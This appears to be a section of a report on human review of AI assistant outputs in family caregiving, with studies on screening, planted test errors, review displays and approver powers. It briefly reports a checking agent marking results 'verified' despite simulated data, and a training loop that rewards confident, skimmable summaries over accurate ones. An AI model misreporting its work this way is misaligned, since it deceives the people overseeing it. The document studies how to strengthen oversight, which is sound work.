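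In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, reviewing a whole case took about 40% less of the doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the doctors' edits improved diagnostic quality in only four scenarios and reduced it in 13. The doctors had not spoken to the patients, and g-AMIE's proposals were already better than those of the clinicians in the comparison groups, which left more room for harm than for improvement. The trial is decent evidence that reviewing a whole case saves time, but it provides no evidence that doing so helps reviewers catch more errors.

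Products can also reuse approved material. *CataractBot* (2024) describes a chatbot that answers cataract surgery patients' questions immediately and sends a doctor-verified answer later. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) describes a version that adds the doctors' corrections to its knowledge base, which should improve its answers to similar questions.

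Reuse is risky because circumstances change. A story about a lost dog that a father approved in June may be a bad choice in September if the family's own dog has just died. Plans carry the further risk that the agent may not follow them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed an agent would follow its plan. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only what the plan lists, and anything else should go back to the approver.

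### Automatic screening before human review

Software can find some faults more easily than a tired relative can. A separate model can check each draft first and stop the bad ones. The check in Claude Code stopped most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. Screening still misses some faults. A second model checked every g-AMIE reply for medical advice and could have it rewritten up to three times, yet independent doctors found such advice in 10% of the consultations.

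Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. An AI annotator judged that an independent judge reading the record might have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and human review in 33%. Nobody tested these estimates by rerunning the tasks with a judge in place.

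The same records suggest that a warning is not enough. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A family product should hold back a suspect draft instead of sending it on with a note.

Screening may also make the approver less careful. Suppose she catches a share d of faults without a screen and a smaller share d′ once she relies on one that catches a share s. If the screen and the approver miss faults independently, fewer faults reach the recipient only if

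(1 − s) × (1 − d′) < 1 − d.

If the share of faults an approver catches falls from 50% to 20% when a screen is added, the benefit depends on how many faults the screen catches. With a screen that catches 80%, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of faults get past both, far fewer than the 50% she would have missed alone. With a screen that catches 40%, 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% get through, so the company gains almost nothing. Weak screening is most worthwhile for faults she would have missed anyway, such as an unsafe dose.

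### Planted test errors

Companies can't tell from ordinary approvals whether an approver is paying attention. To check, they can insert deliberate errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and see whether she catches them. The software has to stop any she misses from reaching the recipient. The researchers suggest that missed canaries could trigger a break, a change of reviewer or more training. They would also test the agent, for instance by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't.

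Researchers have measured detection in this way with doctors and with Anthropic's testers, so the method works as a measurement. It is unknown whether regular tests would make approvers better, though the programmers who fixed more hidden faults after seeing their earlier results give some reason for hope.

The main difficulty in a family is the small number of tests. If a daughter catches seven of ten planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. At one test a month, those ten tests take ten months. If a company pools 100 tests from many families and the daughters catch 70 of the errors, the interval narrows to roughly 60% to 79%. That is precise enough to judge the product but is of little use for judging any one daughter.

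Planted errors can also frighten people. A fake draft about a fall could send a son rushing to his parent's home, so the company should choose errors that won't alarm anyone and tell approvers in advance that tests occur. The test results are also sensitive. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers at work is a form of surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance. At home, a brother could cite the planted errors his sister missed in an argument about who should manage their mother's money.

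### Displays that help reviewers find faults

Approvers sometimes miss faults because the screen makes them hard to find. An agent that gathers prices or books tickets may take dozens of steps, and many products list them all. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to display these steps, using Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents.

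In the first study, participants used the ordinary display and ran three tasks at once. Among completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten tuna recipe collections and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Others saw a problem and let it go, including one who realised that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

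In the second study, people looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The study compared three handmade summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
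|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. Each display had its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the specification's lead. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

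For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full list of steps. Each requirement linked to its evidence and had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the tasks had wrong answers.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
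| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary one. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right if they were using the new display. They also seem to have been faster with it, though with so few participants the time saved could be due to chance.

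The ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. People in a hurry at home would be less likely to repeat the task.

If the result holds for families, a company should not put a tick beside anything that only the model has checked. Showing the assumptions seems more promising, because participants praised them and family approvers often know facts that contradict them. A daughter who reads "Assumes that your father still takes the morning tablet" knows exactly what to check. Both suggestions are based on a small study of office workers, and nobody has tried them with caregivers.

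### Rotation and limits on workload

Even a good display doesn't help an approver who is too busy to read it. A product could cap the number of requests per day, hold non-urgent ones until a time the approver chooses, or let two siblings take turns approving, a week at a time.

The evidence that breaks or rotation would keep approvers attentive is indirect. Breaks restored attention in Mackworth's experiments on long, unbroken watching, but a study of Swedish nurses did not find the decline that decision fatigue predicts. An enforced break would probably do little for an approver who spends ten minutes a day on reviews. Choosing the time of day seems more useful, because parents said they would skip review on busy evenings. Rotation may also expose problems in one approver's decisions, as when a brother notices that his sister has been blocking every call to an old friend.

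Rotation also lets another relative see the recipient's private affairs, and that relative may know the recipient less well. Many people have only one relative, or none. In one situation that Medda and Gong scripted, no family carer is available and their software passes the task to a professional service, which someone has to pay for and which has to respond.

### A channel for the recipient

The recipient is best placed to notice when an approver blocks too much. If complaints go through the approver, she can dismiss them, and a recipient who depends on her may not want to complain to her. A separate channel for complaints could be a button or a regular question from the assistant, with the answers going to someone the recipient has chosen.

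The study by Meng, Chen and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that recipients have something to report. The researchers interviewed 31 people with cognitive impairment and learned about another 14 from doctors and relatives. Almost everyone with mild impairment described some tension with the protective features of their apps. One man, whose system kept telling him to consult his family, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." The researchers suggest letting users mark decisions as their own and see why the software has involved a relative.

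According to their caregivers, people with severe impairment seldom seemed to object. They may have been content, used the apps less, or no longer been able to say what bothered them. Meng, Chen and colleagues therefore warn against taking silence as a sign of success. Someone has to watch how these people behave, such as whether they turn away when the assistant speaks.

Nobody in the study tried a separate channel for complaints, so the case for one rests on reasoning rather than evidence from the study. The channel needs a person who reads the complaints and has the authority to act on them. It can also be misused, since a swindler could coach an old man to report his careful daughter. Under a good rule from Medda and Gong, a reported concern opens a task for someone to investigate but can't change anyone's permissions by itself.

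### Approver powers that expire

Families set up controls in a crisis and then forget them, so a daughter may still be approving her father's payments two years after he has recovered. If her approval power expires after a set time, somebody has to ask whether he still needs her approval.

In the software that Medda and Gong describe, every approval for a class A3 action records who gave it, their role, its purpose, when it expires and which version of the care plan it was given under. Expired approvals are invalid. When Medda and Gong removed the version check, the software accepted both outdated instructions in their test. This test covered only the software, and no study has followed families whose powers expire.

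People can end up clicking through renewal prompts without reading them. But if the approver's powers lapse too easily, a recipient may lose a protection when they need it. The product should therefore send the prompt well before the expiry date and show what will happen if nobody renews. Control over music or phone calls can return to the recipient. A limit on large payments could stay in place for a few weeks while someone outside the family reviews it.

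### An assistant for a woman with early dementia

Suppose Ruth is 74, has early dementia, and lives alone, an hour from her daughter Helen. Ruth can still make most decisions and wants Helen's help with a few of them. They set up the assistant together. A nurse is present and also talks to Ruth alone. The amounts and times below are untested suggestions.

| What the assistant might do | Who must agree |
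|---|---|
| Play music, read the news, chat, call friends, give reminders Ruth has set, give safety information | Nobody else |
| Tell Helen about Ruth's conversations, mood, driving or missed appointments | Ruth, before Helen sees anything |
| Pay more than $200 to someone new, change a medicine reminder, give a new carer the door code | Ruth first, then Helen |
| Diagnose an illness or change a dose | Neither can approve it, and the question goes to Ruth's doctor |

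The top row is deliberately long. Ruth doesn't need Helen's permission to ring a friend, even one Helen dislikes.

For the next row, the assistant shows Ruth the exact words it would send Helen, such as "Ruth missed the dentist on Tuesday." If Ruth says no or doesn't answer, Helen receives nothing, not even a hint that there was a message. The one exception is immediate danger to life, when the assistant contacts someone Ruth has agreed to in advance.

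The row requiring both Ruth and Helen to agree is short because each can block the other. Helen's agreement is required only because Ruth asked for this safeguard, and Ruth can cancel it for as long as she understands what it does. A pharmacist checks any change to a medicine reminder before either of them sees it.

Helen's silence never counts as approval. The design can borrow from the cataract chatbot, which also sends an answer to a second doctor if the first hasn't verified it within three hours, and reminds both if it is still waiting after six. If Helen doesn't respond to a payment request within a day, the request goes to Ruth's son, whom Ruth has named as the second approver, and the assistant tells Ruth what is holding it up. If neither child answers by the end of the second day, the assistant gives Ruth her bank's phone number, so that her children can't block a payment by ignoring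 it.

A missed tablet needs a quicker response. Medda and Gong work through a case in which a medicine dispenser shows no record of a dose. Ruth may have missed the tablet, but she may also have taken one from another box, or the dispenser may be faulty. The assistant first checks for known faults and planned absences, then gives the reminder she agreed to. It should ask whether she has taken the tablet and never tell her to take another, because a second dose could be dangerous. If she says she took it, the assistant records that she said so.

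If the gap remains unexplained, the assistant asks Helen to ring Ruth, provided Ruth still consents to this. If Ruth has withdrawn her consent, or Helen doesn't reply within the time the pharmacist has set for that medicine, the request goes to the pharmacy or care service instead. Helen's "I'll call her" shows only that she has taken on the task, so the matter stays open until someone reports what happened.

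The family and the nurse review the arrangement after the first month and then every three months. They also meet after a hospital stay, a change of medicines or a second complaint from Ruth about the same kind of decision. If Helen has ignored most requests to approve one kind of output and nothing has gone wrong, that kind probably didn't need her approval.

Helen's powers end after six months unless Ruth renews them in a private conversation with the nurse. If Ruth no longer understands what she is renewing, neither she nor Helen can extend them. Ruth's doctor then assesses which decisions Ruth can still make, and the instructions she left at the start guide the decisions she can't.

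### What to measure

A company that sells such an assistant should measure at least four things:

- *Detection rate*: the share of planted errors that approvers catch, counted separately for faults about the person and faults about the subject.
- *Time per review*: how long approvers spend, and whether they spend longer on harder cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay constant. Faster review can also be a sign of practice or a better display, so time means little without the detection rate.
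- *Outcomes for the recipient*: for Ruth, whether she takes the right medicines, sees her friends, gets upset by messages and still starts things herself. Meng, Chen and colleagues would also ask whether users understand what the AI tells them and feel in control.
- *Contested decisions*: how often recipients object, what they object to and how often they get the decision changed. If Ruth never objects, someone should check that she knows how.

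Most companies will find the approval rate easier to collect than any of these, but, as with the two parents who each approved 94% of stories, it can't show whether the drafts are good or the approvers are careless. In the trial by Vedadi and colleagues, the overseeing doctors accepted 93.3% of the messages that g-AMIE drafted, sometimes after editing, and the same share of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But when independent doctors rated the overall quality of the results, including the edits and decisions, they gave favourable ratings to 68.3% of the g-AMIE cases and 43.3% of the others.

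Training on approvals can make the rate even more misleading. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training then leads the model to produce more of them, which makes careful review even harder. Any of the four measures could also become a target. For example, a company trying to reduce contested decisions could make Ruth's complaint button harder to find.
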